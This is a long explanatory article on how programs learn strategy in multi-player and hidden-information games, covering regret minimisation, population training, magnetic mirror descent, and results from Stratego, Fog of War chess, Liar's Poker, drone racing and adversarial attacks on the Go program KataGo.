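Suppose Ana starts by bluffing with half her low cards, and Ben calls throughout the first round. A bluff loses 2 chips and giving up loses 1, so her policy loses 1.5 on average. Her regret is +0.5 for giving up and −0.5 for bluffing, so in the second round she always gives up. This time Ben folds throughout, so a bluff would have won 1 chip where she lost 1. That raises her regret for bluffing by 2, to 1.5, while her regret for giving up stays at 0.5, so in the third round she bluffs 75% of the time.

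Her policy has gone from 50% to 0% to 75%, but the average settles. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that after T rounds, a player's average regret per round is at most a constant divided by √T. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average policy.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has just under 10^18 game states. They reduced this to about 1.65 × 10^12 by treating similar hands as identical. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a best response to the resulting strategy could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure applies only within the simplified game, so an opponent who can tell apart the hands that the program treats as identical might win more.

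Details of the averaging make a large difference. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR and kept the versions with the lowest exploitability. The resulting algorithm beat every human-designed version they compared it with on 15 of 18 small games. Its most important feature was that it left the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, when the policies were still poor, out of the average. Without this feature, the final exploitability was typically about 100 times higher on games that the search hadn't used.

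### Growing a population of opponents

A program can also keep its old policies and train against a mixture of them. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, for example for a Nash equilibrium, to get a mixture of policies.
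3. Train a new policy as a best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the first addition is paper. The equilibrium of the rock-and-paper table is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. The table then contains all three moves, and its equilibrium is the correct one, which is to play each move a third of the time. If each new policy trained only against the latest one, the policies would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever.

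If the best responses are exact and step 2 uses a Nash equilibrium, this becomes an older method called *double oracle*, whose exploitability goes to zero in two-player zero-sum games. That may take a very long time, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games in which the work grows exponentially. In practice, each best response also requires a full reinforcement-learning run, which finds only an approximate one. The table also takes far more computation to fill as players are added, because a hundred policies each gives 10,000 combinations for two players and 100 million for four.

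A *league* is a more hand-designed population. The one behind AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had main agents, "main exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and "league exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the whole pool. Straka and colleagues describe population methods as two nested loops, in which the inner loop trains one policy and the outer loop chooses its opponents. They asked whether a good enough inner loop would be enough without the outer loop.

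### Damping the updates

*Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD) has no outer loop. It comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, whose first author later led the Stratego project. At each update, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[Q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old).

The first term is the average action value under π. KL is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the second term pulls the policy toward a fixed policy ρ, the "magnet", and the third limits the size of the update. The solution is

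π_new(a) ∝ [π_old(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηQ(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

If Ben calls half of Ana's bets, bluffing with a low card is worth half a chip more than giving up. With α = η = 0.1 and a magnet that gives both actions equal probability, one update raises her bluffing rate from 50% to 51.2%.

The guarantee has the same form as the condition in the worked example. If η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly a change in the policies changes the players' gradients, then each update divides a measure of distance from the resting point by at least 1 + ηα. The guarantee therefore requires smaller steps when the magnet is weaker. The current policy itself converges, so nobody has to compute or store an average.

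The method converges to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player gives up a little reward for more randomness, so some exploitability remains unless α shrinks during training. The proof covers only games with a single decision per player, or sequential games in a special mathematical form. The version that works with neural networks applies the update separately at each information set and has only experimental support. *The Harder Path* (2026), which studies players who see only the payoffs from their own actions, describes the same trade-off, in which a stronger pull speeds up convergence but shifts the equilibrium.

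Moving the magnet can remove the remaining error. *Regularised Nash dynamics* (R-NaD) periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy and starts again. The solutions of these successive games converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as Holeček and Lisý explain. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for their own method. They built a practical version from standard policy gradients and ran it on games as large as no-limit Texas hold'em.

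A fixed magnet that treats all actions equally is also wasteful when most actions are terrible. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a running average of the network's own recent parameters, which moves away from bad actions as the policy stops using them. This moving magnet did no better than a fixed one on a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. The researchers then made the players steer across a small grid to reach a square for rock, paper or scissors, with a heavy penalty for missing. The moving magnet converged within 2 million steps. One fixed-magnet version made no progress for about 7 million steps, and the other stayed highly exploitable throughout.

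### Simple methods against elaborate ones

Researchers built neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR largely because they believed that ordinary policy gradients fail in games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier tests had used bad settings. All three terms of MMD have counterparts in standard methods such as *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). PPO limits the size of each update and usually adds a bonus for *entropy*, or randomness, which acts much like a magnet that treats all actions equally. But the bonus that works well in these games is larger than people normally use in single-player problems, so earlier researchers may never have tried it.

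The team compared seven algorithms. Three were the general-purpose policy gradient methods PPO, its relative PPG, and MMD. The other four were R-NaD and neural versions of fictitious play (NFSP), double oracle (PSRO) and CFR (ESCHER). The five test games were a form of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game had 6 to 27 million information sets, which made it much larger than the usual benchmarks but small enough for the team to compute exploitability exactly in about 30 to 90 seconds. Earlier studies of large games had mostly relied on matches between programs, whose results are hard to interpret when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

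The team gave every algorithm the same amount of tuning. For each game, they tried 50 random settings with three runs each, then gave the best five settings ten fresh runs, because the best of 50 will have been partly lucky. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

The three general-purpose methods did best, and about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO found an exact equilibrium of one Hex variant in some runs but did poorly on three of the other games. ESCHER was never competitive. Direct matches between the programs produced similar results.

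This is strong evidence that any comparison should include a well-tuned simple method, but weaker evidence that the elaborate methods are inferior. Rudolph and colleagues expected this result, though they published their code and every run. Four of the five games resemble each other, and the team left dozens of variants of PSRO and NFSP untested. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps.

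Results from much larger games support the same conclusion. The Stratego and Generals.io programs both learned against current copies of themselves, with no league. Straka and colleagues used PPO with an entropy bonus and found no improvement when they instead pulled the policy toward several hand-written strategies.

### What an equilibrium promises

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff. With hers, Ana averages a third of a chip per hand whatever Ben does, even if he knows her policy. If the players take turns in each seat, an equilibrium player at worst breaks even over time. It also doesn't matter if the two players have learned different equilibria, because all equilibria have the same value and a player's strategy from one forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from any other.

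The guarantee is only a minimum, since Ana could earn more against a Ben who calls too often.

With a third player, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees even the minimum. Suppose Cleo joins Ana and Ben in a new game where each shows heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays a chip to each of the others. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. But if Ben and Cleo both switch to heads every time while Ana keeps choosing at random, she is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses a chip per round on average. The equilibrium protects her only if one opponent changes at a time. Ben and Cleo don't have to conspire, since two programs might learn the same habit independently.

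The game also has more than one equilibrium, since everyone can show heads or everyone can show tails. If Ana has learned tails and the others have learned heads, she loses two chips every round, even though each player's policy is part of an equilibrium. Two firms that would both profit from a common technical standard have the same problem if each has settled on a different one. Training a program to equilibrium doesn't reveal which equilibrium its future opponents or partners will expect.

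### Why learning may not reach an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium can be hard. John Nash proved that every finite game has one, but his proof doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Linear programming finds one efficiently in two-player zero-sum games. In 2006 computer scientists proved that the problem for games in general is *PPAD-complete*, even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and a fast method for any complete problem in the class would give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists. The result applies to the worst case, so many particular games may still be easy.

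Another obstacle is that players often do not know one another's goals. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied *uncoupled* learning rules, in which each player sees what the others do but not what they are trying to achieve. Nearly all practical learning methods are uncoupled, and a firm that can see a rival's prices but not its costs also has to learn this way. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, uncoupled rule that reacts only to current policies can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

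One proof uses three players in a circle. Each has two options and earns a point for choosing differently from the next player. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each option with 50% probability. Suppose the first player drifts to 51% on one option while the other two stay at 50%. A tiny change to the third player's payoffs would create a game in which these probabilities are the equilibrium. A rule that always converges to equilibrium must leave the first player at 51% in that game. But the first player can't see the third player's payoffs, so the rule must also leave the first player at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.

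The same argument applies to each player, so none corrects its own drift. The growth rates of small disturbances in different directions therefore add up to zero. If some disturbances shrink, others must grow, and the equilibrium is unstable.

This result does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because Ana knows that Ben's payoffs are the negative of her own. It also does not apply to some other special families, including *potential games*, in which a single function captures every player's incentives.

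### What remains with more players or mixed motives

Players can respond by searching instead of adjusting smoothly. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players can reach equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember some of the past. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough for play to eventually settle on one, though this could take a very long time in a large game.

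Another response is to aim for a *correlated equilibrium*, which is easier to reach. A shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light is the standard example. In the game with Cleo, a public coin toss that tells everyone what to show would serve as the signal. Some uncoupled rules, including some based on regret, reach correlated equilibria, and a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium from a payoff table.

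*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the population method PSRO is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) therefore computes a correlated equilibrium over the table of policies instead, for any number of players with any mix of shared and conflicting interests. But each player's policy is only good if the others follow the same signal, and a program that plays with strangers has no such signal.

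The remaining option is to run the two-player methods in games with more players and measure how they do. This can work well in small games. The version of CFR that Li and colleagues found brought exploitability below 0.001 in a three-player form of Leduc poker, a miniature card game. With three players, though, exploitability is the average amount a player could gain by deviating alone, so a low value doesn't guarantee protection against two opponents who change their strategies together.

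Good evidence also comes from team games, where players on the same side share a goal. The methods behind the Stratego program set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. Teammates that train together have in effect already agreed on an equilibrium, so they avoid the choice between equilibria that strangers would face. Evidence is thinner for players who each pursue their own aims. The Generals.io simulator supports free-for-all games, but Straka and colleagues trained and tested their program only on two-player games.

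## How well do trained systems play when an exact simulator exists?

In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and Pluribus later won at tables of six, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* recounts. Six-player poker was a harder problem, because an equilibrium strategy no longer limits how much a player can lose. But *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) points out that most players fold early, so most hands soon come down to two people. Six-player poker therefore tests play against several opponents less than it might seem. In 2019 AlphaStar and OpenAI Five reached expert level at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 with the help of very large-scale self-play.

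Later programs have surpassed part of this work. The poker programs searched by tracking everything the players might hold. Two players' cards in hold'em allow about 1.6 million combinations, but no computer could track the more than 10^33 possible layouts in Stratego. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used no search, and Google DeepMind (2022) reported that it had reached an all-time top-three rank on Gravon, an online Stratego site. A much cheaper program has since played far better. Progress has been slower in Diplomacy, a board game for seven in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Meta's program Cicero placed in the top 10% of an online league, and Meta described it as human-level, not superhuman. After the latest Stratego result, Clubic still listed Diplomacy and bridge among the open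 challenges. A program beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but only in a version without the bidding.

### Ataraxos at Stratego

The cheaper program is Ataraxos, a Stratego player that Sokota and colleagues trained by gradually reducing how strongly training pushed it toward random play. Stratego is played on a ten-by-ten board, and whoever captures the opponent's flag wins. When two pieces meet, both players see what the pieces are, and at least one piece leaves the board.

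Ataraxos learned the two phases of the game with separate networks. The setup network places the pieces one square at a time. The move network picks a piece and a destination, and also predicts who will win. Every finished game trains both. In one comparison run, the researchers replaced the learned setups with random ones, and progress levelled off. Random setups are weak, and training on them also gave the move network wrong assumptions about where an opponent keeps its pieces.

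After self-play ended, the researchers trained a third network, the *belief network*, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then chooses each move in four steps:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides. It averages the network's predictions of the result at the positions it reaches.
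3. It raises the probability of the moves with higher averages, using a single update of magnetic mirror descent that applies only to this decision.
4. It picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

The version that played people used 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves each in step 2 and took about 1.3 seconds per decision. This search added 123 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the move network alone.

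The update in step 3 has to stay close to what the move network would have done. When the researchers removed the term that keeps it close, the rating fell by 485 points, to far below that of the network with no search. The opponent in the continuations plays like the move network, so an unrestrained search finds moves that work only against that style of play. The quality of the guesses in step 1 seems to matter less. Basing them on an opponent who moves at random lowered the rating by about 70 points, and the margins of error overlap.

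Ataraxos trained on 163 million games averaging nearly 1,300 moves each. The final runs would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices, not counting earlier experiments or salaries. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training cost $3 million to $4.5 million and used 5.5 billion games. Ataraxos had a fast simulator, but it also learned more from each game, since it needed only about a thirtieth as many.

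In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The researchers spread the games over three weeks and told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Strong Stratego players take risks and randomise, so even the best normally lose some games to other good players. Evenly matched players would very rarely produce such a lopsided score. At the world championship a few weeks later, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

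DeepNash's record shows why the design of such a match matters. It won 42 of 50 games on Gravon in 2022, but its opponents did not know that they were facing a program, or that its strategy was fixed and could be studied. Sokota and colleagues, who developed a rival program, say that most strong players had left the site by then. Later results support them. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won, including Niemeijer. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

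Players noticed that Ataraxos attacks with valuable pieces near the front, hides its flag in back corners that people consider hard to defend, and tries some bluffs that people consider far too risky. It also stalls when it is losing, which some players find rude. Ataraxos learned through self-play, without human games to imitate, so nothing in its training favored human conventions.

The same techniques worked in three other games. Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces, which makes it shorter and more dependent on luck. Without search, the program won 50-game matches against the players ranked fourth, third and first in the world, though it beat the top-ranked player, Niemeijer, by only 26 to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him again by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though the first match had given him 50 games to study its setups.

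In Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team tries to score the maximum 25 points using a limited number of hints. Ataraxos averaged between 24.4 and 24.9 points, depending on the number of players. It scored 25 in 90% of three-player games but only 58% of five-player games. In *dou dizhu*, it beat PerfectDou, the best earlier program, over 10,000 deals, with the two programs also swapping roles.

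### Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that reached a similar level with almost no training of its own. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. The number of positions consistent with what a player has seen can go from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves.

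A million positions fit in a computer's memory, unlike 10^33 layouts, so Obscuro keeps a complete list of them. For each move, it randomly samples up to a few hundred positions from the list and builds a small game from them. It then alternates between solving this game with a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimisation and adding further moves to the lines of play that seem most likely. When time runs out, it chooses a move from the solution.

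The difficulty lies in what each player knows about the other's knowledge. A position that Obscuro has ruled out may still matter, because the opponent may not know that Obscuro has ruled it out. Following such chains of reasoning to the end can bring in 10^18 positions. Obscuro drops a position once it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. In theory this can discard a relevant position, so the method has no guarantee, but it keeps enough of the reasoning for Obscuro to bluff.

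In Zhang and Sandholm's tests, Obscuro scored 85% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying skill. It also beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in fast games over two days, and the player had the night in between to study the first ten games.

Obscuro depends on an outside chess engine, Stockfish, to evaluate the positions at the ends of its search. Stockfish evaluates each position as if both players could see the whole board. The full program scored 82% against a version that replaced Stockfish with a simple count of pieces and visible squares. That weaker version still scored 55% against the previous best program, so the search itself adds strength. For a game with no close relative that already has a strong engine, someone would first have to train an evaluator.

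Another test of Obscuro complicates the rule that a strong player must randomise. Obscuro randomises among at most three moves and often commits to one, yet it scored 70% against a version that randomised more freely. But that opponent did not adapt between games, so it could not have exploited a predictable habit.

### Results with more than two players

Liar's Poker was popular among Wall Street traders in the 1980s. Each player holds a few secret digits, and players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The others must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder can make one more bid or have the digits counted. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong. Unlike in Texas hold'em, nobody drops out partway through.

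Dewey and colleagues trained a program called Solly on small versions of the game, using the algorithm behind DeepNash. They tested it against veterans who had played for thousands of dollars, with 100 hands in each format:

| Format | Hands Solly won | Units won per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | 48% | −4 | 10 |
| Two players, five digits each | 55% | +10 | 10 |
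| Three players, three digits each | 54% | +17 | 15 |

With three players, the units are more informative than the share of hands, because a failed bid has two winners. Dewey and colleagues describe this as elite human play. The results are consistent with that description, but also with a program somewhat worse than the veterans, since none of the three differs clearly from breaking even.

The researchers also trained opponents specifically to beat Solly. One won about 12 units per 100 hands in the two-player, three-digit game, and another won about 25 per 100 against two copies of Solly in the three-player game. A better-trained opponent might win more, so these figures are minimums. Solly's strategy was clearly still beatable, even in a game this small.

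Drone racing adds physical danger to competition. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to race small four-rotor drones around a 75-metre track with seven gates. It trained entirely in simulation for 27 hours on one graphics card. The simulator included a rough model of the air that each drone pushes down onto others. The researchers also varied the simulated physics of the drones so that the program could not rely on exact values.

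The program raced against its own earlier versions, mostly recent ones, in three-quarters of its training rounds. In the rest, it raced against a fixed league of 20 other programs. Four of these had learned to fly alone as fast as possible and ignored their opponents. The other 16 came from a group of four programs that had trained together.

The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Flying alone, he finished all ten trials, with a best time of 17.1 seconds for three laps, compared with 16.1 for the program. In five one-on-one races, the program always finished, while Schaepper covered 53% of the distance on average before crashing. In four races against three programs, the programs' drones covered 92% of the distance and his covered 58%. He was usually behind and took greater risks to catch up.

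These races are weak evidence of strategic skill. There were only nine, and a faster drone that takes the lead can mostly ignore the one behind it. Schaepper also flew by the view from an onboard camera, whereas a motion-capture system gave the program the position and speed of every drone. Clark notes in *Import AI 460* that the program ran on a separate computer, not on the drone.

The simulated races are more informative about interaction. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 four-drone races between programs trained in different ways. Programs trained alone had the fastest laps, averaging 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most races. Those trained in the league averaged 4.96 seconds and finished most often. The solo-trained programs still came first more often than any others, so flying recklessly might have been the better policy if only first place counted.

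The four programs that had trained together almost never hit one another. Each had settled on its own line around the track. When each raced copies of itself, average completion dropped to about 60%, because avoiding collisions had depended on which other programs were flying. The league-trained program's average completion was about 90% in the same test. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, it was 56%.

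### Is hidden information the barrier?

In business and politics, much is hidden and results take a long time, but the games show that neither feature alone is enough to stop a program from learning. Stratego hides more information than any game that machines had mastered before, and its self-play games ran to nearly 1,300 moves. In Generals.io, the program received one result about every 730 turns.

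Programs can also learn to play well when luck affects the outcome. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes programs trained to play *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights a series of monsters. A playthrough takes about 800 decisions, and the reward comes mainly from beating the major enemies and winning at the end. Chance decides which cards and enemies appear, so skill alone does not determine the result. After 1.3 to 6.7 billion practice decisions per character, the programs won 62% to 77% of playthroughs at the highest difficulty without any search. Human players of all levels who uploaded their results won 11% to 20%, which is weak evidence about how the programs compare with experts. On a public livestream of the released game, the programs won 645 of 866 playthroughs, close to the 642.5 expected from earlier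 tests.

Solly's results against people are the least decisive of all, even though its three-digit game lasts only a few bids and each opponent has just 27 possible hands. Chance has a large effect on so short a game, and the sample was only 100 hands. Still, the amount of hidden information evidently does not determine how well a trained program will do against people.

Hidden information did stop some methods. The kind of search used in poker programs could not handle Stratego, and DeepNash fell short of the top players despite training that cost millions of dollars. The method then changed, while the amount of hidden information stayed the same.

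Apart from drone racing, all these results come from games with fixed rules that a computer can run exactly. *AlphaDefect* even trained on the game's own code. The simulators are fast enough for millions of attempts, and nobody disputes the final score. Most of the games have one player or two sides. The successes share nearly all these features, so we can't tell from them which ones a program could do without.

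A simulator can also provide hidden information during training, as it did for Ataraxos's belief network. *AlphaDefect* likewise has a critic that receives the order of the cards and the coming fights during training, though the part that chooses actions never does. The unknowns in these games are also limited in kind. A Stratego player knows which 40 pieces the opponent has and only has to work out where they are. A firm, by contrast, may not know what kinds of plan its rival is considering, and it may never find out which offers the rival would have accepted.

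The evidence is thinnest for settings where several players have partly shared interests. Drone racers all want to win and avoid collisions, but they can't make promises or form alliances. Cicero could do both, and it played at a good human level but did not clearly surpass the best players. Hanabi requires real cooperation, but Ataraxos cooperated only with itself, and the drones that trained together show that habits formed with familiar partners can work badly with others.

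The new programs also didn't have to invent actions. A Stratego move consists of a piece and the square it moves to, and *Slay the Spire 2* supplies a list of legal choices at every decision. A manager dealing with a supplier, by contrast, can offer a longer contract, propose a joint venture or start making the part in-house, and no list covers everything the supplier might propose in return.

How well trained systems handle rule changes remains largely untested. Stratego's rules stayed the same throughout training and play. The developer of *Slay the Spire 2* is still revising the game, and Chen and colleagues report results on two versions released in the autumn of 2026. They give results for three characters on the earlier version and three on the later one, so the figures don't show how much skill a system keeps after an update.

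In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) suggests that the techniques behind Ataraxos could be used in business negotiations and cybersecurity. Sokota and colleagues limit their own forecast to strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

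## Why can a system that beats champions lose to a weak opponent?

Matches and ladder ratings measure how well a program does against the opponents it happens to meet. They don't show how it would do against an opponent built specifically to beat it.

Even in rock-paper-scissors, the policy that scores best against a field of players can lose every game to a weak opponent. Suppose a win earns a point, a loss loses a point and a tie earns nothing, and the players at a tournament choose rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. A program that always plays paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a game against this field. No other policy does as well, since rock breaks even, scissors loses 0.4 points a game, and the equilibrium policy of choosing each a third of the time also breaks even. The paper program should therefore win the tournament, but a player who always chooses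 scissors would beat it every time, despite losing to the field as a whole.

A policy's *average strength* is its average score against a particular field of opponents. Its *worst-case strength* is its score against the opponent it does worst against. Always playing paper gives the highest possible average strength against this field, but the lowest possible worst-case strength.

### How to measure exploitability

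Exploitability puts a number on the worst case. Call the policy σ. Let u(σ′, σ) be what an opponent earns on average by playing σ′ against it, and let v be what the opponent would earn if both sides played an equilibrium. Then

exploitability(σ) = max u(σ′, σ) − v,

where the maximum is over every policy σ′ that the opponent could choose.

Take a policy that plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. The opponent has three pure choices:

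- Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.
- Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.
- Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, so it earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

Mixing these choices only averages their earnings, so the best response is to play paper every time. Equilibrium play earns zero, so the exploitability is 0.1 points a game. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that every policy that never randomises is maximally exploitable in this game.

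Rudolph and colleagues average the figure over both seats in a game where the seats differ, like Ana and Ben's. Other researchers report the sum, so published figures for the same policies can differ by a factor of two.

An equilibrium player is no use as a test opponent here, because the program that always plays paper breaks even against someone who chooses at random. Exposing the program's weakness requires a best response to its particular policy.

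In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to a frozen policy. Because the policy no longer changes, the opponent faces a single-player problem, which the computer can solve by working backward from the end of the game. At each information set, it weights the hidden possibilities by how likely chance and the frozen policy are to have produced them, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. Leduc poker has only 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues did this calculation for their much larger test games, but nobody can do it for Stratego or full-size Go.

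In games of that size, researchers have to search for a good attacker and settle for the best one they find. Poker researchers have a method called *local best response* that takes little computation. The attacker uses the program's known policy to work out how likely the program is to hold each hand, given the bets so far. It then picks the action that would earn the most if both players only checked or called from then on. This attacker misses any plan that needs a later bet, but whatever it wins reflects a real weakness in the program.

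A more general method is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The target doesn't change, so the attacker avoids the circling that makes self-play difficult. An opponent trained to beat one system is called an *adversarial policy*, and it may play terribly against other opponents.

Dewey and colleagues used this method on Solly, their Liar's Poker program. They trained a separate attacker for each seat, for a million steps, against frozen copies of Solly. In the three-player game, the attackers won about 1 unit a hand from an early version of Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps. They won about a quarter of that against versions with much more training. An attacker with hidden layers four times as large did no better, which suggests that network size wasn't limiting its winnings. But all these attackers used the same learning algorithm, and a different one might have won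 more.

In the two-player, three-digit game, the trained attacker won about three times as much per hand from Solly as the Wall Street veterans did. The veterans played only 100 hands, so their figure is very uncertain, but a system can clearly play a close match against experts and still have a weakness that none of them fully exploited.

A trained attacker's winnings are only a *lower bound* on exploitability, because the true best response wins at least as much and perhaps far more. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since the search may have been too short or got stuck. If a weakness exists and each training run has a 20% chance of finding it, ten independent runs will all miss it about 11% of the time.

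A failed attempt to find a weakness is thus hard to interpret without knowing how many runs there were, whether they started from different points, and how much computation they used. Its meaning also depends on whether the attacker could read the program's parameters, test its reaction to any position, or only play games against it. If the program searches before it moves, the report should also give the amount of search, since more search can make a weakness harder to exploit.

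### The attack on KataGo

The best-studied example is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network predicts the most plausible moves in a position and who will win. A search then tries promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. KataGo plays itself using this search, and the network learns to predict the stronger play that results.

Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European professional. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that KataGo could weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds in a July 2026 match (*‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*).

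That match gives a good idea of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had studied the program for months and won 2–1, but with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted even one win as a success, and that Shin still wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap. His wins came from conventional play. In one, he followed a sequence of more than 50 opening moves without error and later won a fight in the centre, and in the other he concentrated on securing territory.

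Nearly four years earlier, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had described an attacker that beat KataGo with no head start but loses to amateurs. The researchers had "grey-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't use its parameters to design the attack. They trained the attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

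The attacker won 97% of its games against a KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move. Against KataGo without search, it won all 1,000 games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 97% win rate gives the attacker an average of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 points a game. If it played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least 0.94 on a scale where the maximum is 1, the exploitability of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper.

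Two facts about Go help explain the attack. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The attacker first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a loop, and the attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. In one game that *Adversarial policies in Go* analyses, this began on move 74 and took more than 100 further moves. KataGo has many chances to save the loop but doesn't detect the danger, and it still predicts a win with high confidence long after the loop is beyond saving. Much more search didn't always prevent this, and the paper shows the attacker winning the same way against a KataGo that used 10 million visits per move.

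Researchers had already found adversarial policies in contests between simulated humanoids, but those victims played below human level and might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. Lack of skill can't explain KataGo's losses, because its ordinary play was far too strong.

### Why self-play left the gap

KataGo lost because it misjudged a type of position that it had rarely met. Go has no hidden information, so the loss did not happen because KataGo was too predictable or because its training cycled through the same strategies.

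In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains how players quickly tell whether an eye is real. If the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it, the eye is usually false. This rule fails for a group that loops back on itself, which can survive on two eyes that both look false. KataGo's network seems to have learned patterns like this from ordinary groups and wrongly extended them to loops. People also get loops wrong at first, but Wu says they usually understand after a few examples.

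Self-play doesn't easily correct such a mistake because both players share it. If KataGo wrongly rates its loop as safe, so does the copy it plays against, which is therefore unlikely to attack it. Loops are also rare in self-play, so there are few games to learn from. An outside program trained only to beat KataGo is rewarded for exploiting the mistake.

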